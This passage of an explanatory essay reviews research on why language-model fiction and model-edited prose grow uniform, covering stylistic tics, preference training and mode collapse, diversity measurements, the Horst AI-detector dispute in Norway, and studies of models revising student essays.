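The story has many such phrases. Its constraints are "humming like a server farm at midnight", but "at midnight" adds nothing because a server farm hums the same way at noon. Thursday is a "liminal day that tastes of almost-Friday", which sounds mysterious but only means that Thursday comes before Friday. "A democracy of ghosts", perhaps the best phrase in the story, already appears in Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*.

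Such prose can be flat even though it avoids the likely words that make other generated prose bland. The model picks an unlikely word nearly everywhere, so a reader soon learns to expect an odd pairing in every sentence and is no longer surprised. Winterson and nostalgebraist could both be right, since a formula that is hard to see in one story becomes obvious after ten. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about plots, which can seem novel to a reader who hasn't seen the model's other attempts.

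Measurements of other models suggest that language models generally favor atmosphere. Russell and colleagues found images of smell in 82% of machine stories and 57% of human ones. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) reports that human story openings tend to follow characters through habitual movement and action, while machine openings put mood first.

### Which habits have faded

For a while, the em dash was the most popular sign of machine writing. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked models for thousand-word essays and counted the dashes. GPT-4o used 4.12 per thousand words, GPT-4.1 used 10.62, GPT-5.4 used 1.43 and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so the dash was never a reliable test. When Freeburg asked Claude Opus 4.6 for flowing prose without headings, bullet points or other formatting, its rate fell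 to 0.19, although the request didn't mention dashes.

Contrast has gone the other way. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 research papers from 2019 and had them write the papers. These are the rates per thousand words:

| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
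| The original authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

When GPT-6 Sol revised its own papers, it used "rather than" slightly less often, and its use of "X, not Y" rose to 1.77. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also used "rather than" in nearly every paper, though less often than the two newer GPT models. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite an industry study of web articles in which GPT-6 Astra used similar corrective phrasing about 12 times as often as people did.

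Two of the researchers also judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" in real papers, without knowing the year of each. About one in ten of the 2026 uses annoyed them, compared with almost none of the 2019 uses. They seldom agreed on which ones, but about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one that annoyed each of them. These counts come from academic writing and Freeburg's from essays, so the rates in fiction may differ.

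The storytelling habits are harder to remove because they aren't tied to particular phrases. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove the seven faults on Chakrabarty and colleagues' list. The classifier that uses only narrative choices scored 95.5% on the original stories and 93.9% on the rewritten ones.

The 2026 models also differ from one another in some ways. Events escalate less in Claude's stories than in those from any other source. Gossip moves the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. Gemini's stories have bleak and oppressive settings 88% of the time. Kimi K2.5 has the fewest distinctive traits and was the hardest for the classifier to identify.

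## Why training flattens prose

These habits could come from pretraining, the example answers in instruction tuning, preference training or the sampling settings. Researchers have good evidence that the training after pretraining makes a model's stories more alike, but they are less sure which part of that training causes it. The popular explanation, that raters prefer familiar text, fits only some of the findings.

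### Likely words and literary ones

Pretraining teaches a model to give a high probability to whatever usually comes next, and literature often puts something else there. Digital Orientalist's *Cognitive Stylometry as an LLM-Based Methodology in Chinese Literary Studies* shows this in a few sentences by the Hong Kong novelist Dung Kai-cheung about a woman who can hear radio signals. It measures how much each Chinese character surprises a model, which is the same quantity that training minimizes. The model, trained on modern Chinese, gave low probabilities to the names of the people in the story, to the odd epithet "upright" for the woman's husband, and to her words in Cantonese, which appear amid the standard Chinese without quotation marks. But after the first two characters of the word for "supernatural", it gave the third a probability of nearly 1. Some of the surprise has little to do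 with art, since any invented name is hard to predict and the model had trained on little written Cantonese.

Whole novels show a similar pattern. In *Perplexing Canon*, Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues (2024) used three language models to measure the perplexity of 20th-century novels in English. The novels that experts consider canonical had higher perplexity than a broader control group. One main reason was that they used more nouns and a more varied vocabulary. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) also reports high perplexity for Nobel laureates' novels, but below-average perplexity for bestsellers and for books that readers rate highly on Goodreads. So a predictable book can be very popular, which matters when training depends on ratings.

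*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared authors with models on short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 2010 and 2019 and on stories from writing workshops. A model received each story up to a given sentence and wrote its own next sentence, equal in length to the author's. Sui then computed how surprising each of the two sentences was to that same model. Across 28 models, the authors' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising per token as the models' own. The gap was wider for *The New Yorker* stories than for the workshop stories.

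Part of the gap comes from the method, because a sentence sampled from a model's own probabilities is bound to be fairly likely under that model. Sui therefore also measured how much the preceding story raised each sentence's probability, compared with the sentence on its own. The increase was larger for the models' sentences than for human ones, so the models kept closer to what the context suggested.

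A model trained only to predict text can still write unlikely sentences, because a program that samples from its full distribution will pick an improbable word about as often as the model expects one. Sui sampled this way, but even base models fell short of the human authors. This is probably because an author knows things that can't be inferred from the text so far. For example, the author may have decided at the start that the narrator's sister is lying, and choose words accordingly.

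The gap was larger for chat and reasoning models than for the base models they came from, so later training adds to the problem. Sui also found that more surprising text tended to get higher quality scores, though the benefit shrank at the extremes, as one would expect, since a page of random words is very surprising but has no literary merit.

### What preference training does to the probabilities

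Preference training shifts probability toward answers with a high reward, the score that stands for how much raters would like them. If it pursued the reward alone, it would put all the probability on the best-scoring answer. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. The best compromise between reward and penalty has an exact formula:

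$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a complete answer, $p_0(x)$ is its probability under the starting model, $p^*(x)$ is its probability after ideal training, $r(x)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all answers gives probabilities that add up to one.

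Suppose a story has reached "She opened the letter and", and the model can continue in only three ways. Raters give "wept" a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the probability of "wept" by $e^{2}$, or about 7.39.

| Continuation | Probability before | Reward | Multiplier | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wept | 0.5 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.88 |
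| laughed | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| ate it | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Training can make a model settle on one answer or a few, which is usually called mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability, so diversity can vanish even when training works exactly as its designers intended. Suppose a woman weeps in 50 of every 100 stories a model writes, and training then gives stories in which she weeps one more point of reward. She would weep in 88 of them if β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, were 0.5, and in 98 if it were 0.25.

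They also note that the formula preserves the starting model's probability ratio between two answers with the same reward. If raters gave "ate it" a reward of 1 as well, its probability would rise to only 0.27, with "wept" at 0.68. The ordinary continuation would therefore still be 2.5 times as likely as an unusual one that raters like just as much.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, with the penalty in place, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the pursuit of reward, which the penalty only opposes. Both papers are right, but when β is small, the probability an answer keeps can be tiny. With β at 0.1, the woman would eat the letter about once in 55,000 stories.

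The formula can also favour unlikely text. If a showy simile had a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 3, while everything else had a reward of 0, a β of 0.5 would raise the simile's probability to 0.80. This could explain why some models put an odd pairing of words in nearly every sentence, and why a construction such as "X, not Y" can become much more common from one model to the next. But developers publish little about their rewards, so outsiders can't check this.

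### What the raters reward

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters favour text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which people had rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, but people tended to rate the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability as more helpful.

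Zhang and colleagues model the reward as the answer's true quality plus $\alpha \log p_0(x)$, where α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula gives

$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

With α and β both at 0.5, the exponent on $p_0$ is 2. If the three things the woman might do with her letter are equally good, their probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This has the same effect as sampling complete answers, instead of single tokens, at a temperature of 0.5. Raters with a slight taste for the familiar could therefore flatten a model's stories even if they never preferred a worse story to a better one.

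The estimate of α is less convincing than the algebra. Even among equally correct answers, a clear, well-organised one may be both more typical and more helpful than a muddled one. The dataset also mostly tested helpfulness, which isn't the main thing a reader wants from a story.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones written by a Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion parameters and two chat models built on it. People recruited online compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or which they preferred. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, but never the one rated most pleasant. Its coffee poem rated most original begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one by a chat model begins "Rich aroma fills the air".

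Raters' preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, though with only four topics these figures are rough. If they hold up, a reward based on such raters would depend little on originality, and the model would become less original wherever that made its writing more pleasant.

Averaging people's ratings may also flatten prose. Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp (2025) found that complex, canon-like novels divide readers on Goodreads, while mainstream ones get more uniform ratings. A book that half its readers love and half hate gets a middling average. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 people's opinions on each pair of answers to open-ended questions, and people often disagreed. Reward models predicted human ratings less well for the answers that divided people, even though those answers were about as good overall as the others.

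The same bias might occur when a model does the rating. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Every copy wrote short stories and chose the better story in pairs written by the other family. Training raised no judge's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point over its base model, though the data can't rule out a shift of up to about five points on the most unequal pairs. Training therefore did little to make these models prefer predictable stories, but this doesn't settle what human raters prefer.

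### Machine-written examples and sampling settings

Chat models now write many of the example answers that developers use in instruction tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model family with published training data. Almost all of the Think version's roughly 2.3 million examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version learned from a broader mixture that included text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

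They measured variety by generating 16 answers to each prompt and calculating how much they differed in meaning, averaged over 15 kinds of task. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Olmo 3 version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
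| RL-Zero | none | none | the only stage | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while learning from the two models' answers, before it saw any preference pairs. Instruct began this stage as a copy of Think and recovered about 40% of the lost variety, probably because its examples came from more sources. But the two sets of examples also differ in content, including the long written-out reasoning in Think's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more sources. RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with rewards mostly for results such as correct mathematics and code, kept nearly all of the base model's variety.

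Shared examples might also explain why models from different companies resemble one another. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues also found identical phrases in DeepSeek-V3's and GPT-4o's product descriptions of a phone case. They mention shared data and machine-written text as possible causes, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for anyone to confirm this.

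The user or the developer also chooses how to sample. Two common methods discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling set to 0.9 adds tokens in order of likelihood until their probabilities total at least 0.9, and discards the rest. In the textbook example, where "all" leads with 0.44, this cuts only "that", at 0.08. Min-p sampling set to 0.1 discards tokens less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, so here it keeps all four. It is supposed to remove nonsense when one token is much likelier than the rest and allow variety when several are similarly likely, so that one can raise the temperature safely.

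Neither method helps much when the model has already put nearly all the probability on one option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when chat models had to pick among options that should be equally likely, they returned the same one in over 94% of calls. In some cases the gap between the raw scores exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Even a temperature of 2 would leave odds of about 1,100 to one. Writing a story is more complicated than picking from a list, but choosing a heroine's name is much the same kind of task.

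### Base models against chat models

In most tests, base models are less repetitive than chat models, which suggests that prediction alone doesn't make prose flat. Zhang and colleagues followed a 70-billion-parameter model through its training and measured the variety of its poems at each stage. The base model scored 45.4%, on a scale where 100% means the poems have nothing in common. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied stories from two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and used a base model from each family to measure how surprising the other family's stories were. The stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token after chat training for OLMo-2, and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr, with nearly all of the drop at the example-answer stage.

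In all these cases, training on example answers reduced variety more than preference training did, which counts against the view that raters are the main cause. However, many of the examples come from chat models that have already had preference training, so raters' tastes may still reach the new model indirectly. Which kind of training reduces variety more also depends on the training recipe. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which example answers preserved diversity and preference training reduced it.

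A simpler experiment by West and Potts supports the idea that training exaggerates tendencies the base model already has. They asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The chat models chose 7 far more often, and one chose it most of the time.

Training can make stories less varied and still improve them. The Olmo 3 base model's 16 stories on one prompt were equivalent to 6.9 distinct ones, compared with only about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet the grader, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept the base model's variety and won about half of its comparisons. So chat training greatly helps someone who wants one competent story, and the lost variety matters only when that person, or many other people,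 ask for more. The real difference in quality may be smaller, because Karouzos and colleagues ran the base model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of its recommended 1.0, and the grader was itself a chat model.

The loss of variety was in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, Think's variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model told nearly the same story in many different wordings. Similarly, GPT-4's endings to Kafka's "Give It Up!" mostly sent the man left or right. The more varied wording is harder to reconcile with the stock phrases that critics complain about, but stories can have a varied vocabulary and still all use "unspoken".

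### Is everyone's river the same river?

The best-known evidence of sameness across models comes from Jiang and colleagues, who had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They used a neural network to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

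In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. "River" appeared in 80.5% of their answers, compared with 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the original models. But people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and Jiang and colleagues didn't ask any people for metaphors, so models that faithfully copied human habits might be just as repetitive. Metaphors for time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

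They also questioned the 0.8 threshold. Two answers to the same question share a language, a topic and usually a length, so they get fairly high similarity scores even when their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas, such as a river and a thief who steals hours, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The answers are therefore still somewhat repetitive, but less than the original comparison suggested.

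Asking people the same questions would show how much of this is peculiar to machines. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Getting more variety from the same model

Raising the sampling temperature, the obvious remedy, has well-known limits. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which higher temperature was weakly related to judged novelty and more strongly related to incoherence. Min-p sampling did little better in Jiang and colleagues' test. At a temperature of 2, it reduced the number of nearly identical answers, but 61% of pairs still exceeded the 0.8 similarity threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p's result is weak evidence about other remedies, because the human ratings its inventors collected show no advantage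 over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity.

Changing the request works better, at least by some measures. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic. The strongest, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers (the number of independent directions in which they varied) from 43.7 to 120.2. It also reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good.

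Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers with their probabilities, a method they call verbalized sampling. The user can also ask that each answer have a probability below 0.10, which pushes the model toward less common ideas. They reason that a chat model asked for one story gives the most typical story, while one asked for a range of stories gives a typical range. The method multiplied variety in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1. In the 70-billion-parameter model's poems, it kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after preference training, while an ordinary request kept less than a quarter.

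People noticed the difference too. In a separate test, they rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Kind of writing | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for simple questions that have many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, simply asking for all of them covered 92.8% of the correct answers, while asking for probabilities as well covered 87.2%. But for stories the probabilities seem to matter, since asking for five without them made almost no difference.

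In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model asked to continue "Without a goodbye" wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With the new request, it wrote about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. The stories differ, but the prose is much the same. The narrator of the star story remembers "the silent symphony of distant suns" and looks out at "an infinite, inky blackness".

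### Changing the reward

Other researchers have tried to change what training rewards. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) takes its preference data from professional edits, assuming that an editor's version of a passage is better than the original. A reward model trained this way reached 74% accuracy on a benchmark of writing quality, well ahead of earlier methods. Nine professional writers took part in a study to validate the model. The paper still describes the resulting prose as nowhere near expert quality.

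This changes whose taste the reward represents, but the formula still concentrates probability on whatever scores highest. If editors consistently favor plain, specific sentences, a model that follows their corrections closely could become uniformly plain. Removing faults may not improve plots much, since the narrative habits of Gemini's stories largely survived that kind of rewrite.

GX-Chen and colleagues address the concentration directly by raising the reward of good answers to which the starting model gives low probability. The increase is just enough to make all good answers equally likely. If both "wept" and "ate it" are good continuations of the letter story, "ate it" needs an extra reward of $0.5 \times \ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.46. Each then has a probability of 0.48, and "laughed" gets the remaining 0.04. They report more diversity with no loss of quality on language tasks, with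 and without checkable answers, and on molecule design.

The method depends on knowing which answers are good. A program can check answers in mathematics, but fiction requires a judge. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, every model could reliably tell a story from the same words in random order when asked which text was "better". But when asked which was "more creative", one of the trained judges chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

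## What happens to a novelist's style when a model drafts or edits

Many writers paste a paragraph they have already written into a chat model and ask for a better verb or a smoother rhythm. In November 2026, Norwegians argued about how much of a writer's own style remains after this kind of editing, in a dispute over a bestselling crime novel. Outsiders can't compare the novel's drafts from before and after the model's suggestions, but researchers have made that comparison with student essays.

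### A bestseller and two detectors

Jørn Lier Horst writes detective novels about an investigator called Wisting. Early that month the newspaper Aftenposten ran his books through Skrivera, an AI detector for Norwegian, and reported that the detector had flagged six of them. *Den siste saken* (*The Last Case*), which came out in 2025, scored 72.5%. Another detector, Pangram, classified only 34% of the same novel as machine-written.

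Horst confirmed that he uses ChatGPT, and Trond Gram's *Krimkongen skyter seg selv i foten* (2026) summarises his account. He came across it at a literary festival in the Philippines about two years earlier. He asks it about landscapes, climate, building styles and police work, as he once asked Google. He also uses it on his language, "roughly the way I use an editor or copy-editor", discussing the text with it and weighing its suggestions. He says he never leaves the final wording to it and stands by every word. He sees the hunt for writers who use AI as "a running hysteria", according to Politiken's *Avisen 'afslørede' bestsellerforfatter i at bruge ai* (2026).

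Entangled Text's *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (2026) reports that Horst's publisher, Bonnier, says he broke no rules. It also reports his best point against the detector, Skrivera, which gave a 72% AI score to the article he wrote in his own defence. That score discredits Skrivera only if he wrote the article without ChatGPT. If he polished it with ChatGPT, as he does his novels, we would expect a similar score.

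Other scores are ambiguous in the same way. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) reports that the AI detector Pangram rated Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* 78% AI. Ballard denied using AI and said that someone she had hired to edit the book might have. Her publisher, Hachette, cancelled the American edition anyway. The Fortune piece itself scored 82% on the same detector, after its writer had used a model to fix the punctuation and discuss the structure.

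A detector analyzes only the wording of a text, not how it was written. Horst's score is therefore consistent with both his own account and much heavier use of AI. The difference matters financially in Norway because the state buys copies of most new books for public libraries, and Arts Council Norway has said it will stop buying AI-generated novels unless the AI served a specific aesthetic purpose.

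### From action to static description

Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor at the University of Bergen who studies machine-generated stories, examined the prose itself instead of using detectors. In *From action to static descriptions* (2026), she counted the parts of speech in *The Last Case* and in two earlier novels in the series, both of which Horst wrote well before ChatGPT existed. The new novel has more nouns and adjectives, and fewer pronouns and verbs.

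Rettberg connects this with a change in how Horst describes places. In the earlier novels, readers learn about a setting from what the characters do in it. *The Last Case* has more passages that describe the setting while nothing happens. Two invented sentences of 18 words each show how this could alter the counts:

> The kitchen was small, with a worn wooden table, a pale lamp and the smell of old coffee.

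> He pushed the mugs aside to make room for the file, and the table rocked as he sat.

The first sentence has five nouns, five adjectives, one verb and no pronouns. The second has four nouns, no adjectives, four verbs and two pronouns. Both show that the kitchen is shabby, but the second also puts the man in his chair with the file in front of him. A crime novel with many sentences like the first will feel slower, even if each one is good.

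Paul Graham Raven, in *the [noun] [verb]s the [other noun]*, reports two more of Rettberg's findings. Horst's recent novels use more nouns for parts of the body, as *Shy Girl* does. Rettberg also finds "binary oppositions that cancel each other out" in texts including *The Last Case*, for example when a character seems to have one quality but secretly has its opposite.

Rettberg knows these habits from an earlier project. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. So many of the titles included the word "last" that Rettberg laughed when she saw the title of the novel Aftenposten had exposed. That title is weak evidence, since crime novels about a last case were common long before ChatGPT. But the stories are a good guide to what ChatGPT might have suggested to Horst, because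 gpt-4o-mini comes from the same company and roughly the same period.

### Other reasons a novelist might change

Rettberg's comparison shows that the prose changed, but it can't show alone that ChatGPT caused the change, because the novels also differ in other ways, such as plot. Salomonsson Agency's *Den siste saken* describes a story in which a detective's high-school sweetheart vanished many years ago, Wisting's former boss dies suddenly, and Wisting looks after his grandchild. Investigating an old disappearance involves a lot of remembering and reading, which probably calls for fewer action verbs than a manhunt would. A suspicious death would also add some words for body parts.

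Horst may have had a different editor or wanted a slower book. Writers' styles also change over a long series without any help, and two earlier novels are too few to show whether his was already changing. Counting the same features in every Wisting novel would help. If his use of nouns began to rise years before ChatGPT, ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation.

Raven, who writes fiction without AI, recognises the cancelling oppositions in his own work and has described people that way for as long as he can remember. He accepts that models overuse them but assumes they learned the habit from human writers, as he did. He also guesses that the body parts in models' prose come from fan fiction in the training data, much of which is erotic. A simpler explanation is that models usually convey emotion through bodily sensations, such as a tight chest or trembling hands, which increases the number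 of body-part nouns.

Horst might also have picked up some of the habits himself. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened to exclude scripted speech. Words that ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants adopted a chatbot's words after a brief conversation with it and still used them after a distracting task. Someone who has discussed his sentences with ChatGPT for two years could therefore write more like it even when he isn't using it. But this evidence concerns single English words, not broader habits such as a taste for describing rooms.

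Comparing the flagged passages of the novel with the rest would remove several of these doubts. Pangram flagged about a third of *The Last Case*, and those passages share an author, plot, editor and year with the others. If they were much more static, the subject could hardly explain the difference. Some difference would appear automatically, though, because the detector probably responds to a few of the features that Rettberg counted.

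### Three models edit 86 essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) has the same texts before and after editing, which the Norwegian case lacks. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

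One of their measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, shows how far the mix of words in a revision has moved from the mix in the draft. Let $P(w)$ be the share of word $w$ in the draft, $Q(w)$ its share in the revision, and $M(w)$ the average of the two. The standard formula is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 if both versions use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they share no words. If a draft is just the word "cars" repeated, changing half of them to "vehicles" gives a divergence of about 0.31, and changing all of them gives 1.

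The students' own revisions mostly had divergence scores between 0.2 and 0.3, meaning they replaced some words and kept the rest. When asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476 and distorted the meaning least of the three models. The divergence for gpt-5-mini was nearly three times the students', and many of its essays scored above 0.7. Little of a writer's vocabulary survives at that level, even though the model started from the writer's draft.

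All three models also used more adjectives and fewer pronouns than the drafts, and gpt-5-mini used 27% more nouns. Rettberg found the same pattern in Horst's novel, in a different language and genre, which makes it more likely that ChatGPT contributed to the pattern there. However, the match may be partly a coincidence. The essays lost pronouns because the models replaced "I" and personal experience with impersonal argument. A detective novel contains little personal argument, so its loss of pronouns would need another cause, such as more sentences about kitchens and fewer about people.

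One student wrote that self-driving cars may sound like "some futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future", but that companies were testing them "even as this piece is being written". Gemini, told to expand the essay, turned this into "transforming what once seemed like futuristic fiction into a tangible reality", which drops both the film and the student's reference to writing the piece.

### Do writers end up closer together?

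Heavy editing might not make writers more alike if it changes each of them differently, so Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings of the essays to compare the direction of the changes. Students' revisions shifted the essays slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions shifted them much further in the same direction, whichever company's model did the editing. The model-edited essays ended up in a region where no student's essay had been. The plots compress the embeddings to two dimensions, which can exaggerate such patterns, but the result held with several embedding models.

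Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so this is better evidence about content and tone than about style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured style more directly, in three studies covering seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. When models polished or rewrote people's texts, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and the model.

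Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so these percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. A 50% cut in variance shrinks the typical distance from the mean by about 29%, and a 21% cut shrinks it by about 11%. If one writer's sentences average 12 words and another's average 32, a 50% cut in the variance of sentence length that affected everyone equally would narrow the gap from 20 words to about 14. The two writers would still be easy to tell apart after one round of polishing, though less easy than before.

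Sourati and colleagues report that the core content survives, while Abdulhai and colleagues find that models change a text's argument. Both can be true, because an essay can keep its topic and most of its points and still reach a different conclusion. In fiction, a scene may likewise keep every event but lose the narrator's doubt about what happened.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers a model's ideas for very short stories. Readers rated those stories as more creative, especially when the writer was less creative, but the stories resembled one another more than the ones people wrote alone. People did the writing themselves, so the similarity came from the ideas. When a model edits the prose, the wording becomes more similar too.

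### Asking for a lighter touch

A careful writer might hope to avoid all this by telling the model to change as little as possible. Abdulhai and colleagues tried five instructions, which ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. None of the five was an explicit request to keep the writer's voice, but the request for minimal edits comes close. These are the changes from the first draft:

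| Who revised, and how | Adjectives | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| The students themselves | less than 5% either way | less than 5% either way |
| Models, general revision | up 57% to 90% | down 40% to 60% |
| Models, minimal edits only | up 40% to 87% | down 31% to 56% |

Asking for minimal edits made surprisingly little difference. Even when told to correct only the grammar, a model could change the argument. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that the country was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America is not ready, so the sentence contradicts itself. It also dropped "perhaps". Small qualifying words like this are among the most distinctive features of Kafka's prose, and an editor who cut them as clutter would do it a lot of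 damage.

The expert's specific comments helped somewhat, since the models added even more emotional language without them. All three were small, cheap models from 2025, and a stronger one may follow a narrow instruction better.

The edited texts in the experiment also included every change the model made, whereas Horst says he picks and chooses. Abdulhai and colleagues have some evidence on selective use from a separate trial, in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them could use gpt-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily, and the rest used it for information or advice, or hardly at all.

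The heavy users' essays clustered tightly, away from those of the 45 people who had no model. They used about half as many pronouns and were 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question. The light users' essays looked much like those of people without a model. These results support the research part of Horst's defence but are less reassuring about his language editing, which falls somewhere between light and heavy use. People chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have differed from the start, perhaps by caring less about the question.

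The heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with the result as everyone else. A writer can therefore notice the loss and still accept the text. Horst's drafts and ChatGPT conversations could be much better evidence than any detector of whether he lost anything that way.

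## Training a model on one author's books

Including a few excerpts from an author in the prompt usually moves a chat model only partway towards that author's style, and its default prose tends to show through. Fine-tuning the model on the author's books brings it much closer. The best evidence comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The revised version of the paper has 516 general readers, up from 131 in the first.

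### Fifty authors, one scene each

With the help of five doctoral students in English literature, the researchers chose 50 authors, including Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway, Salman Rushdie, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. For each author, they took one published passage and used a language model to describe its events in detail. The task was to retell that scene in the author's style in up to 450 words.

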